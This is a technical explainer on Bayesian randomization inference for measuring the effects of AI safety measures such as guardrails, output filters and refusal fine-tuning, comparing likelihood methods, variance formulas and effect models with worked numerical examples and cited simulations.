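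The floor is also a sign that BRI is not exactly Bayesian. Fixing prompt 2's treated score at 4.9 already reveals that prompt 2 was treated. The analysis still models the assignment as random, so it uses the same draw twice, once to fix the scores and once to compute the statistic. Huch and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result an approximate Bayesian analysis. An exact one would have to assume a distribution for the missing scores, which the method was designed to avoid.

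### Four ways to avoid a flat likelihood

Counting near misses is called coarsening, and Huch and colleagues compare it with three alternatives. One is a statistic that takes only a few values, such as the rank sum. The analyst ranks all the scores from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the treated ones. Here the treated scores rank second and fourth, so the rank sum is 6. Many assignments give the same rank sum, so exact matches are common and the analyst doesn't have to choose a window width.

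Another option is to add noise to the treatment effect model. A stochastic effect model adds θ plus a random amount to a prompt's control score, so each missing score has a range of possible values. The version in their simulations works only from control scores to treated scores, so the statistic can use only treated scores. In the example, the statistic is the treated mean, 4.15.

The analyst can also replace the randomization distribution with a normal curve that has the same mean and variance. In large experiments, this method takes by far the least computation, because the analyst can calculate the variance from a formula without going through the assignments.

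The next table compares all four. The likelihood columns use the four prompts and show the support for each effect as a fraction of the support for 1.75. The other columns come from a simulation by Huch and colleagues with five units in each arm and 10,000 repetitions. They drew the true effect from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and also used that distribution as the prior.

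| Method | Likelihood at θ = 0 | Likelihood at θ = 6 | Mean squared error | Average length of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsened difference in means | 0.50 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Rank sum | 0.33 | 0.67 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| Stochastic effect model | 0.54 | 0.03 | 43.3 | 28.6 |
| Normal approximation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 38.7 | 26.8 |

The likelihoods for the stochastic model assume noise with a standard deviation of 1. They leave out the actual draw, which gives a treated mean of exactly 4.15 at every θ.

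With only four prompts, the choice of method matters about as much as the data. The rank sum favours an effect of 6 over no effect, while the other three methods favour no effect. Two of the six draws give a rank sum of 6 for any large θ, so effects of 6 and 600 have the same likelihood under the rank sum.

The simulation gives a fairer comparison. With data from ten units, every method improved a good deal on the prior alone, which had a mean squared error of 100.8 and an interval length of 39.2. All four methods' intervals contained the true effect slightly more than 95% of the time. Coarsening had the largest error, apparently because using the draw twice hurts it most. When Huch and colleagues gave each method a statistic from a fresh random draw, which a real analyst could not do, the error fell to 39.5 for coarsening and rose slightly to 39.7 for the normal approximation, leaving almost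 no difference between them.

The normal approximation is the sensible default for most evaluations. Exact counting is practical only for small tests, and Huch and colleagues dropped it when they simulated larger experiments. Ranks are a good choice when a few scores might be very wrong. If the reward model had mistakenly recorded prompt 4's score as 36 instead of 3.6, the difference in means would have changed from 1.75 to −14.45, but the rank sum only from 6 to 5.

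An analyst who doesn't need a prior can avoid flatness by plotting the one-sided p-value of Fisher's test against θ, since a p-value doesn't depend only on exact matches. In the example, the p-value is 1/6 for effects below −0.2, then rises by 1/6 at each of the five isolated values and reaches 1 at the last, much like a cumulative probability.

*Leveraging the Fisher randomization test using confidence distributions* (Luo, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) shows that this curve is approximately a confidence distribution, a single function that summarises the confidence intervals at every level. If the effect is constant, the p-value at the true θ is 0.05 or less in at most 5% of randomizations. The paper also shows how to combine such curves from independent experiments, which could help a developer who tests the same safety instruction on several benchmarks. Unlike a posterior, the curve gives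 her no way to include what she already believed about the instruction.

### Leavitt's normal working likelihood

Leavitt avoids the randomization distribution of the difference in means altogether and evaluates a normal curve instead. The likelihood of an average effect θ is

φ((d − θ) / √V),

where d is the observed difference in means, V is an estimate of its variance and φ is the standard normal density. For V, Leavitt suggests either Neyman's estimate, which uses the spread of scores within each arm, or the variance that d would have if every unit's effect were exactly θ.

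In the example, Neyman's variance estimate is 1.125/2 + 2.88/2 = 2.00, so the standard error is 1.42. The likelihood of an effect of 0 is then 0.47 times that of an effect of 1.75, and the likelihood of an effect of 6 is only 0.01 times that. With the prior spread evenly from −5 to 5, the probability that the instruction helps is 0.89, whereas coarsening gave 0.61 from the same prior and data. The extra confidence comes mostly from the normal curve, whose thin tails rule out large effects that the six possible draws cannot. Fisher's one-sided p-value for these prompts is 2/6, so 0.89 is probably too confident.

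The constant-effect variance gives a more cautious likelihood because it grows as θ moves away from the observed difference. In the example it is ((1.75 − θ)² + 4.005)/3, so an effect of 6 has 0.29 times the likelihood of an effect of 1.75. However far θ moves, the likelihood stays above e^(−(N−1)/2) times its peak, a fraction that is 0.22 for four units and less than 0.0001 for 20. A flat prior therefore needs limits with this variance too. The normal approximation in BRI uses the same variance but also divides the density by its standard deviation, which lowers the likelihood at 6 from 0.29 to 0.12 of its peak.

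Leavitt calls the normal curve a working model, meaning that it is used to build the procedure and nobody has to believe it is true. The central limit theorem would not justify believing it, because the theorem concerns the probability that d falls in a given range, which approaches the normal value as an experiment grows. The likelihood requires the probability of one exact value of d, and d takes only discrete values.

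Leavitt proves two properties that hold however badly the normal curve fits. One is a Bayesian form of unbiasedness. With a flat prior, the posterior peaks at the observed difference in means, d, because the normal curve peaks where θ equals d. Random assignment makes the difference in means correct on average, so the peak is correct on average too. This holds even with two units, one in each arm.

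The other property is consistency, meaning that the posterior concentrates on the true average effect as the number of units grows, provided the prior doesn't exclude it. Measured in standard errors, the gap between d and any wrong θ keeps growing, so the normal density there falls to zero, while the gap between d and the true θ stays within a few standard errors, where the density is still positive. The proof requires that the share of treated units converges to a value between 0 and 1, that the averages, variances and covariance of the potential outcomes also converge, and that extreme scores do not become too common.

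To illustrate consistency, Leavitt simulated 20 units with a true effect of 10. The prior put half its weight on 10 and half on 5. The control scores came from a normal distribution with a variance of 100, so the two candidate effects were about one standard error apart. Copying the population 50 times, to 1,000 units, increased the gap to about eight standard errors, and the posterior concentrated on 10.

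The exact randomization distribution does not have this guarantee. Leavitt shows that the exact likelihood of every wrong effect tends to zero as the experiment grows, but cannot rule out that the likelihood of the true effect does too. The four-prompt example shows how this could happen. The likelihood there was 1/6 almost everywhere, with six possible draws. It would be just as flat with 200 units, but at a value of about 10⁻⁵⁹.

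Neither property guarantees that the posterior has the right width. If an analyst mistakenly divided V by 100, the intervals would be ten times too narrow, but the posterior would still peak at the difference in means and concentrate on the true effect. Justifying the width therefore requires justifying the variance estimate.

### What happens in large experiments

Huch and colleagues describe Leavitt's approach as a special case of theirs that assumes a constant effect and uses the difference in means as the statistic. Their main theoretical result, a Bernstein–von Mises theorem, covers many other treatment effect models and statistics. Theorems of this kind show that, with enough data, the posterior approaches a normal distribution and the prior stops mattering.

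The theorem requires known assignment probabilities that do not depend on the potential outcomes, as many summary statistics as parameters, and parameters that lie within a bounded range. As the experiment grows, exactly one parameter value must make the statistic's expected value match the observed one, and the expected value must change smoothly around that parameter value. The statistic's variance, scaled by the number of units, must converge. The prior must be bounded, and it must be positive and continuous near the matching parameter value.

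The most demanding condition is that the randomization distribution must be close to normal for every θ in the range, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. This can fail if a few scores are so extreme that the statistic depends mainly on which arm they are assigned to. It is a concern when most of the harm in an evaluation comes from a handful of catastrophic runs.

The proof uses coarsening to avoid a flat likelihood, with a window that narrows as the experiment grows. The window has to become small compared with the statistic's spread, so that it doesn't blur the posterior, but stay wide enough to contain many assignments, so that the normal approximation works inside it. With one parameter, the best width is proportional to N^(−3/4). The error in the approximate likelihood then shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many units. With two parameters, halving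 it takes 64 times as many. Huch and colleagues expect statistics that need no coarsening, such as the rank sum, to do better, with an error that halves when the number of units quadruples.

When the effect varies across units, the posterior based on the constant-effect model and the difference in means still concentrates around the average effect, but its width can be wrong.

The theorem also connects BRI to the older Hodges–Lehmann estimator. This estimate is the value of θ at which a statistic's expected value under randomization equals its observed value. In the example, the six differences for any θ average to θ, and the observed difference is 1.75, so the estimate is 1.75. One can also find it by running the randomization test for every θ and taking the θ with the largest p-value. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) does this and gets the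 usual unbiased estimator. Huch and colleagues prove that, in large experiments, the difference between BRI's posterior mean and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is negligible compared with the statistical error of either.

This lets the analyst choose an estimator by choosing a statistic. Suppose, as before, that the riskiest tasks get a guardrail with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.5. The guardrail arm then has too many risky tasks, so the plain difference in means is misleading. To correct for this, the analyst can divide each score by the probability that its task would be assigned to the arm it ended up in. If the statistic is the difference between the two arms' weighted totals, divided by N, BRI's posterior mean approaches the standard inverse-probability-weighted estimate.

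It also means that BRI adds little in large, simple experiments unless the prior is strong. In simulations by Huch and colleagues with 200 units per arm, the average 95% interval was 4.39 long for BRI with the normal approximation and 4.37 for the ordinary difference in means, and the mean squared errors were 1.23 and 1.25. The gain was clearer with ten units per arm, where the errors were 20.8 and 24.9, but the prior in that simulation was exactly right.

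### What the statistic leaves out

Reducing the data to a statistic throws some of it away. Lewis, MacEachern and Lee (2018), in *Bayesian Restricted Likelihood Methods*, describe the cost by splitting the likelihood of the full data y into two factors:

f(y | θ) = f(T(y) | θ) × f(y | θ, T(y)).

The first factor is the probability of the statistic T, and the second is the probability of the rest of the data given T. An analyst who uses only T drops the second factor. This loses information if that factor depends on θ and the model behind it is right, but it can improve the answer if the model is wrong.

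Lewis and colleagues analyze annual telephone calls in Belgium from 1950 to 1973. For several years in the 1960s, the records gave the length of the calls in minutes instead of the number of calls. A standard Bayesian regression on all the data produced very wide predictions. When they used only robust estimates of the trend, which give little weight to outlying points, the predictions came close to those from a regression that left out the bad years, and they didn't have to model how the records went wrong. An evaluation log in which the scoring code changed halfway through would pose the same kind of problem.

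Lewis and colleagues start from a complete model of the data, so their second factor could be informative. In BRI, by contrast, the likelihood of the full data is flat, so using a statistic doesn't sacrifice a better randomization-based answer. It does lose information that a correct model of the scores could have provided. Leavitt accepts this loss in exchange for guarantees that don't depend on such a model.

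The developer should choose a statistic that responds to the effect she cares about. The difference in means ignores the spread of the scores in each arm, even though the constant-effect model implies that the instruction shifts every score equally and so leaves the spread unchanged. In the example, the treated scores are 1.5 apart and the control scores are 2.4 apart. That difference could easily be chance with two prompts in each arm, but with 200, a similar difference in spread would be strong evidence against a constant effect. A posterior based on the difference in means would not reflect that evidence.

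## What is assumed in place of an outcome distribution

Bayesian randomization inference (BRI) usually needs no assumption about the distribution of the scores, but it does need one about how the intervention changes them. The simplest assumption, that every score changes by the same amount, is rarely true of a guardrail. This error hardly affects the posterior for the average effect in a large test with two arms of equal size, but with unequal arms it can make the posterior twice as wide as it should be, or less than half as wide.

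### The usual Bayesian analysis

*Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (Rubin, 1978) treats the analysis of an experiment as a prediction problem. The analyst has seen each task's score in one arm and has to predict its score in the other. She chooses a distribution for the pairs of potential outcomes and uses the observed scores to update its parameters. She then draws a set of parameters from their posterior, uses them to draw every missing score, and calculates the average effect. Repeating this thousands of times gives a posterior for the average effect.

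The assignment probabilities drop out of this calculation if they depend only on recorded information, but the outcome model must then include that information. Suppose half the tasks are risky and get a guardrail with probability 0.8, while the others get it with probability 0.5. The guardrail cuts the violation rate from 20% to 6% on risky tasks and from 2% to 0.6% on the others, so the true average effect is −7.7 percentage points. A model that fits one violation rate to each arm and ignores risk would give about −3.2 points, because the guardrail arm has a larger share of risky tasks. BRI can correct for this by weighting the scores by the assignment probabilities.

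Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution can also make intervals too narrow. Suppose violations average 0.5 per run with a variance of 4, because a few runs go badly wrong. A Poisson model sets the variance equal to the mean, 0.5, so its 95% intervals are about 2.8 times too narrow and contain the true effect only about half the time.

The analyst also has to assume a correlation between a task's two potential scores. Li and colleagues point out that the data contain no information about it, so its posterior is usually the same as its prior. They suggest repeating the analysis for correlations from 0 to 1. If the scores have a variance of 9 without the guardrail and 1 with it, and each arm has 500 runs, the posterior standard deviation of the average effect on these tasks rises from about 0.10 to 0.13 over that range. The correlation doesn't affect the posterior for the average effect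 in a larger population.

A wrong outcome model matters less when treatment is randomly assigned. Rubin argued for classical randomized designs because they make a valid Bayesian analysis less sensitive to the prior specification. Li and colleagues add that even with a wrong linear model, the estimate approaches the true average effect as the experiment grows. The Poisson model in the example would also get the average about right, and only its error bar would be wrong. An outcome model can also predict the effect on an individual task or on tasks outside the test, which BRI with a difference in means cannot do.

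### What BRI needs instead

BRI needs known assignment probabilities, no interference between units (the subject of a later section), a treatment effect model, a statistic and a prior.

The developer sets the assignment probabilities, but discarding runs after assignment can invalidate them. Suppose the guardrail makes some long tasks time out, and the developer deletes those runs. The guardrail arm then lacks some of its hardest tasks, so the remaining runs no longer follow the probabilities she chose. She can avoid this problem by keeping the timed-out runs and giving them their own score.

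If she can't recover the lost runs, she can test how much they matter with a method that Huch and colleagues suggest for observational studies. She would let a unit's probability of treatment depend on its potential outcome and repeat the analysis for several strengths of that dependence.

Because BRI treats the observed scores as fixed, the developer strictly needs a prior for the effect θ given those scores, but not given which arm each came from. Huch and colleagues argue that the scores alone provide almost no information about θ, and illustrate this with one simulated set of scores that fits a positive, a near-zero and a negative effect. The developer can therefore use whatever prior she held before the test. She should write it down before looking at the results, since choosing it afterwards could mean using the same data twice.

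### Effects that are the same for every task, and effects that involve chance

The constant-effect model can fill in a missing score in either arm, so the analyst can use a statistic that involves both arms, such as the difference in means.

Assuming the same effect for every unit makes little sense for pass-or-fail outcomes. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (Ding and Dasgupta, 2015) shows that a constant effect on such outcomes must be −1, 0 or 1. A guardrail that cuts the violation rate from 10% to 3% must therefore prevent violations on some tasks and change nothing on others.

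A more natural model is that this guardrail turns a violation into a safe outcome with probability q and never makes a safe run unsafe. The violation rate with the guardrail is then 1 − q times the rate without it, so 0.03 = 0.10 × (1 − q) and q is 0.7. This model is stochastic, because chance determines which violations the guardrail stops. It is also one-directional, because it predicts the treated outcome from the control outcome but can't be used to infer whether a safe run with the guardrail would have been safe without it. That inference would require the overall violation rate without the guardrail, which is part of the outcome distribution that BRI is meant to avoid.

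Suppose each arm has 1,000 tasks, with 100 violations in the control arm and 30 in the guardrail arm. The statistic is the number of violations in the guardrail arm. A new random draw would put about half the tasks from each original arm into the new guardrail arm. On average, 15 of the 30 violations that happened with the guardrail would be there, along with 50 of the 100 that happened without it. Each of those 50 would remain a violation with probability 1 − q. The expected total is

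15 + 50 × (1 − q),

which equals the observed 30 when q = 0.7. With a prior for q spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a normal approximation to the likelihood, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.84.

That interval is wider than necessary, since the standard interval for a ratio of two rates puts q between 0.55 and 0.80. The likelihood counts the randomness in the guardrail's effect more than once, because chance already affected which treated tasks had violations, and the model then adds new chance outcomes for the control tasks. Adding more runs doesn't remove the extra width. The theorem that gives BRI posteriors the right width in large experiments doesn't apply here, because the expected total depends on violation counts that vary from draw to draw.

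*Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) uses the same idea in an outcome model. It describes a treatment by its baseline risk, efficacy and side effects, and puts a separate beta prior (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1) on each. Efficacy corresponds to q, and baseline risk is the extra quantity that BRI leaves out.

It would be useful to add side effects to the guardrail model. If the guardrail also caused a violation in 1% of runs that would otherwise be safe, q would have to be 0.79 to produce the same 3% rate. The two violation rates are the same in this case as in the one with no side effects and q = 0.7, so the developer has to rely on a prior to distinguish them.

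For continuous scores, Huch and colleagues give a one-directional model in which the treated score is the control score plus a constant α and some random noise. This model can only increase the spread of the scores, whereas a guardrail that works best on the worst tasks reduces it. They therefore also give a version with a slope, β:

treated score = α + β × control score + noise.

If β is below 1, the effect changes with the control score, and the spread can shrink. Neither version requires assuming a distribution for the control scores.

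### Unequal effects with unequal arms

Suppose the analyst uses the constant-effect model and the difference in means, but the guardrail helps some tasks more than others. In a large experiment, the posterior still centres on the average effect, and a comparison of two formulas shows how wrong its width can be. If π is the share of tasks in the treated arm, Huch and colleagues show that BRI's posterior variance, multiplied by the number of tasks, approaches

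Var(y₁)/(1 − π) + Var(y₀)/π,

where y₁ and y₀ are the scores with and without the guardrail. Neyman's conservative variance, multiplied in the same way, is

Var(y₁)/π + Var(y₀)/(1 − π).

The arm shares are swapped because BRI assumes a constant effect, which would leave the spread of the scores unchanged. It therefore subtracts θ from the treated scores and pools the two arms to estimate a single variance. The larger arm has more weight in this estimate, but the uncertainty in the difference comes mostly from the smaller arm, which has fewer scores to average. If the two arms have different variances, the pooled estimate is too close to the larger arm's variance.

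The next table uses a variance of 9 without the guardrail and 1 with it. The last column shows how often BRI's 95% interval would contain the true average effect if Neyman's variance were exactly right.

| Share with guardrail | BRI variance | Neyman variance | BRI interval width relative to Neyman's | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91.1 | 20.0 | 2.13 | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 37.3 | 16.0 | 1.53 | 99.7% |
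| 0.50 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.75 | 16.0 | 37.3 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 20.0 | 91.1 | 0.47 | 64% |

Neyman's variance is slightly too large for the average effect on just the tasks in the test, so the 64% would be between 65% and 69%, depending on how the two potential scores are correlated.

Developers could easily run into this error in either direction. A guardrail that works tends to reduce the variance by removing the worst outcomes. If a cautious developer tries it on 10% of runs, the posterior will be too wide, which wastes data but is otherwise safe. If a developer already trusts the guardrail and keeps only 10% of runs as a control, the posterior will be too narrow. With 1,000 runs, the second developer's 95% interval would extend 0.28 either side of the estimate when it should extend about 0.59.

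### Equal arms or a different variance

The easiest solution is to make the arms the same size, because the two formulas are then identical. This reduces precision somewhat. In the example, the best design would put a quarter of the tasks in the guardrail arm, because scores vary less there, and equal arms would need 25% more runs to match its precision.

Randomization tests also benefit from arms of equal size. *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020) examines twelve test statistics in large, completely randomized experiments. All twelve give tests with correct false-alarm rates for the average effect if the arms are equal in size or the effect is constant. If neither condition holds, only four are sure to do so, and each of them divides the estimated effect by a standard error that allows the arms to have different variances.

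For pass-or-fail outcomes, the result is exact even in small tests. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves that with equal arms, Fisher's test is valid for the hypothesis of no average effect, even if the treatment helps some units and harms others. In the earlier filter example, with ten tasks in each arm, the one-sided p-value of 0.085 is therefore valid for testing whether the filter helps on average. When the arms are unequal, doubling the one-sided p-value keeps the test valid. The paper also gives an example with more than two outcome levels in which the test rejects too often.

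A developer who already has data from unequal arms can use Leavitt's normal likelihood with Neyman's variance estimate. This estimate uses each arm's own variance and size, so it remains valid in large experiments when effects differ. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* similarly recommends a test statistic that divides the estimate by its standard error. In large experiments, the randomization distribution of that statistic is close to a standard normal curve, which Leavitt uses as the likelihood.

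Leavitt's method also works with other conservative variance estimates, and a better one exists for pass-or-fail outcomes. Because effects on such outcomes cannot all be equal unless they are −1, 0 or 1, Ding and Dasgupta can calculate the least amount by which they must vary. Subtracting the corresponding term from Neyman's estimate gives

p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ − 1) + p₀(1 − p₀)/(n₀ − 1) − |d|(1 − |d|)/(N − 1),

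where p₁ and p₀ are the observed rates and d is their difference. For violation rates of 3% and 10% with 1,000 tasks in each arm, this shortens the 95% interval from 7 ± 2.1 percentage points to 7 ± 1.8. Ding and Dasgupta warn that the subtraction can make the variance too small in small samples.

Leavitt's use of Neyman's estimate has a similar weakness in small tests. It treats the estimated variance as known, and an estimate from a few scores is often much too low.

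### Using the same assignment twice

BRI has its own problem in small tests because it uses the same random draw twice. Simulations can show how much this matters, because if an analyst draws the true effect from the prior and does an exact Bayesian calculation, her 95% intervals must contain the true effect 95% of the time on average.

With five units in each arm, BRI fails this test because its intervals contain the true effect too often. In simulations by Huch and colleagues, its 95% intervals did so between 95.9% and 98.0% of the time, depending on the method used to avoid a flat likelihood. When they took the statistic from a fresh random draw instead, coverage was between 94.9% and 95.5%, which suggests that the double use caused the excess coverage.

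The double use also makes the intervals longer. The fresh draw shortened them by 18% for the coarsened difference in means, but by only 4% for the normal approximation. This is another reason to prefer the normal approximation.

The next table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in experiments of increasing size. Limited-information Bayes uses the estimated sampling distribution of the difference in means as its likelihood, so it is close to Leavitt's method with Neyman's variance.

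| Units per arm | Ordinary difference in means | Limited-information Bayes | BRI, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.2% | 89.3% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 40 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

With 200 units per arm, the choice of method makes almost no difference to coverage. With five or ten, BRI is clearly better than the other two. But these simulations favoured BRI, since the effect was constant, the arms were equal and the prior was exactly right. They don't show how BRI would perform in a small test with unequal arms and a guardrail that helps only some tasks. In such a test, a developer has to choose between a variance formula that may be wrong and a variance estimate that is unreliable.

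BRI's errors in these simulations were conservative. Other Bayesian methods for causal effects also depart from a strict application of Bayes' rule. For example, when the assignment probabilities are unknown, analysts often estimate them first and then put the estimates into an outcome model. Li and colleagues call this "not dogmatically Bayesian", but explain that estimating everything together can be worse, because a wrong outcome model would distort the estimated assignment probabilities and bias the effect estimate.

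### Checking the effect model: a fast-food experiment

Huch and colleagues tried BRI on two trials of menu design, which they analysed as a single experiment. In the trials, 1,743 UK adults ordered a meal from a virtual fast-food restaurant. Each was randomly assigned a menu with either 25% or 75% low-calorie items. Those given the 75% menu ordered 71 fewer calories on average. When Huch and colleagues simulated 100,000 assignments, assuming the menu had no effect on anyone, the difference was never that large.

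They then checked whether the effect could be the same for everyone. If it were, both groups' orders would have the same variance apart from chance, but one group's variance was about 1.6 times the other's. To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 20,000 values of θ from the posterior. For each, they used the constant-effect model to fill in the missing orders, made a new random assignment and recalculated the ratio of the variances. None of the 20,000 ratios exceeded the observed one, which is strong evidence against a constant effect.

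The failed check gives little reason to doubt the estimate of 71 calories. Each participant had an equal chance of getting either menu, so the two groups were about the same size and the error in BRI's variance formula was small. The failed check mainly shows that the menu's effect varied from person to person.

A successful check would be less informative. Two arms can have equal variances even if the effects differ, for instance if a guardrail makes some tasks safer and an equal number of similar tasks less safe. The check also has little power in small tests. With five normally distributed scores in each arm, one arm's variance will be at least 9.6 times the other's in 5% of tests by chance, so even the ninefold difference in the guardrail example would often go undetected.

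Huch and colleagues next fitted the model with a slope, using the mean and standard deviation of the orders from the healthier menu as the statistics. This model reproduced both statistics but not the skew of the orders. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve and added three statistics that describe the shape of the distribution. The new model passed all their checks but took 3.4 hours to fit, compared with less than four seconds for the constant-effect model.

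The final model gave clear evidence of a reduction only for people who would have ordered between about 840 and 1,050 calories from the less healthy menu. Huch and colleagues suggest that later studies could examine whether such menus help those who order the most.

That finding is much less certain than the rejection of a constant effect. Nobody ordered from both menus, so the experiment contains no direct evidence about how a person's two orders are related. The flexible model estimates six parameters from five statistics, and the slope model estimates three from two. The statistics alone can't determine the parameters, so the estimates also depend on the prior and the assumed form of the curve.

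In the guardrail example, suppose scores measure harm and average 5 without the guardrail and 2 with it, with variances of 9 and 1 as before. A model with slope 1/3 and no noise fits these figures exactly, and so does one with slope 0 and noise of variance 1. For a task that would score 11 without the guardrail, the first model predicts a score of 4 with it and the second predicts 2. Both models give the same average effect, so a developer who needs only that average can ignore the difference. But these data can't show how well the guardrail handles the most harmful tasks. To learn that, a developer would do better to record a measure of risk before the test and estimate the effect separately for high-risk and low-risk tasks.

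### Doing without an effect model

In *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, Kline and Masten (2025) calculate a range for the average effect without assuming an effect model. In their example, six units have outcomes between 0 and 1. The three treated units score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and the three control units score 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Each unit's score under the other condition is missing. Filling in these six scores with the most extreme possible values gives an average effect between −1/6 and 5/6.

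To narrow that range, they assume that the average of the missing scores in each column is within K of the average of the observed scores. With K = 0.3, the missing treated scores must average at least 0.47, and the missing control scores at most 0.4. The average effect then lies between 0.37 and 0.83. In the full invented table, it is 0.55.

The analyst can use the random assignment to work out which values of K are reasonable. For any complete table of potential outcomes, she can calculate the probability that a random assignment produces an imbalance of at most K. She doesn't know the true table, so she uses the smallest such probability among all the tables that fit the data. The K for which this probability is 90% gives a range that contains the true average effect in at least 90% of assignments. This holds for an experiment of any size, even if the effects differ between units.

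The range also has a Bayesian interpretation. Kline and Masten show that these smallest probabilities form a valid and very cautious prior for the size of the imbalance. In one application with ten units, the 90% range for the effect was about −6 to 22, and the effect had at least a 65% probability of being zero or positive.

The method gives lower limits on such probabilities instead of a full posterior, and it requires scores with known upper and lower limits or some similar restriction. Its prior describes the imbalance between the arms, so it has no obvious place for what a developer learned from an earlier version of the guardrail. The ranges can be wide, although the only comparable intervals Kline and Masten found were at least 3.5 times wider in their applications. For a very small test with unequal arms and scores from 0 to 1, the method is probably a safer choice than a constant-effect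 posterior.

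## What a fixed outcome means when a model samples its answers

The table of potential outcomes gives each task one score in each arm, but a language model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the prompts switched between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance across these 20 settings.

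Agents' results also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A benchmark score based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most likely word, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 percentage points.

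A developer can still treat outcomes as fixed if she counts the random numbers used to sample each answer as part of the unit. Her analysis is then valid for the runs she did, but she usually wants to know about answers the model hasn't given yet.

### Fixing the noise as well as the task

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and a sampler picks one at random, favouring high scores. The Gumbel-max sampler does this by adding a random number to each score and taking the token with the highest total. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that the model, the prompt and these random numbers together determine the whole answer. If the grader also involves chance, the outcome is fixed only when the grader's random numbers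 are fixed too.

Suppose the computer draws two sets of noise for each prompt before the assignment, one for a control run and one for a treated run. Each cell of the table then contains a single number, and the assignment determines which of a prompt's two numbers the developer sees. The methods for fixed outcomes therefore also work for sampled answers, as long as the assignment doesn't depend on the noise.

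The fixed table leaves out every other answer the model might have given. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) describes how Neyman handled a similar problem in 1935. He wrote each plot's potential yield as a fixed mean plus a random "technical error", then compared the means. Kempthorne objected in 1952 that this was artificial, because it imagined repeating the experiment under the same conditions with only the errors changing. A field trial can't be repeated that way, but a developer does this whenever she runs the same prompt again.

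Some theorists treat the outcome itself as random. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) discusses the stochastic counterfactuals that Robins and Greenland proposed in 2000, which give a unit a probability of each outcome in each arm instead of a fixed outcome. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) similarly defines a model's outcome as a random variable whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the inputs. Fixed and random outcomes both fit the same data, so the choice between them depends on which effect the developer wants to estimate.

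### Four effects that a developer might mean

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests and compares it with the old model on 200 prompts. The old model violates the policy 50% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. The new model violates it 10% of the time on every prompt. The average violation rate is 30% for the old model and 10% for the new one. The developer randomly assigns 100 prompts to each model and runs each prompt once.

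| Effect | What could have come out differently | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| In these runs | The assignment | 3.9 points |
| On these prompts, with fresh answers | The assignment and the answers | 5.3 points |
| On new prompts | The assignment, the answers and the prompts | 5.5 points |
| Of the training method | All of these and the training run | Unknown from one fine-tuned model |

The standard errors in the first three rows come from Neyman's variance formula and differ only in its last term, which is subtracted. Violation rates of 10% and 30% give variances of 0.09 and 0.21, so with 100 prompts in each arm the first two terms add up to 0.0030. For new prompts, the developer subtracts nothing, so the standard error is the square root of 0.0030, or 5.5 points. For fresh answers to the same prompts, she subtracts the variance of the prompts' expected effects, 0.04, divided by 200.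 For these runs alone, she subtracts the variance of the difference between each prompt's two potential runs, 0.30, divided by 200.

The usual error bar leaves out the last term, which is subtracted, so it is 5.5 points, wide enough for all three effects. A posterior based on Leavitt's normal likelihood and Neyman's variance estimate therefore works for both fresh and recorded answers. It also works for new prompts if the 200 are a random sample from the same population. The urn likelihood for pass-or-fail outcomes keeps the subtracted term, so its posterior describes only these runs and can be too narrow for anything broader.

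*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider set, because generalizing to the wider set adds uncertainty from the choice of questions.

A developer deciding whether to ship a model usually needs the effect on new prompts, since users will send new ones. If she is only worried about a fixed list, such as known jailbreaks, the effect on these prompts is enough. She rarely wants the effect in these runs unless she is auditing a particular batch.

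### Whether a safety measure can make a run worse

A filter that replaces some finished answers with a refusal cannot create a violation in a single-turn test if the grader counts refusals as safe. The model writes the same answer with or without the filter, so monotonicity holds for every run.

Fine-tuning is different because the new model writes its own answer. If the two models sample independently, only the new one violates the policy on 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of prompts. The reverse happens on 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, so the average effect is still a reduction of 20 percentage points. No prompt has a higher violation rate after fine-tuning, so the 7% comes entirely from random sampling.

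The 7% also depends on the two models' noise being independent. With shared noise, the figure could be as low as zero, with 20% of runs improving. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest bounds that an A/B test can put on the share of units harmed. For violation rates of 30% and 10%, those bounds are zero and 10%.

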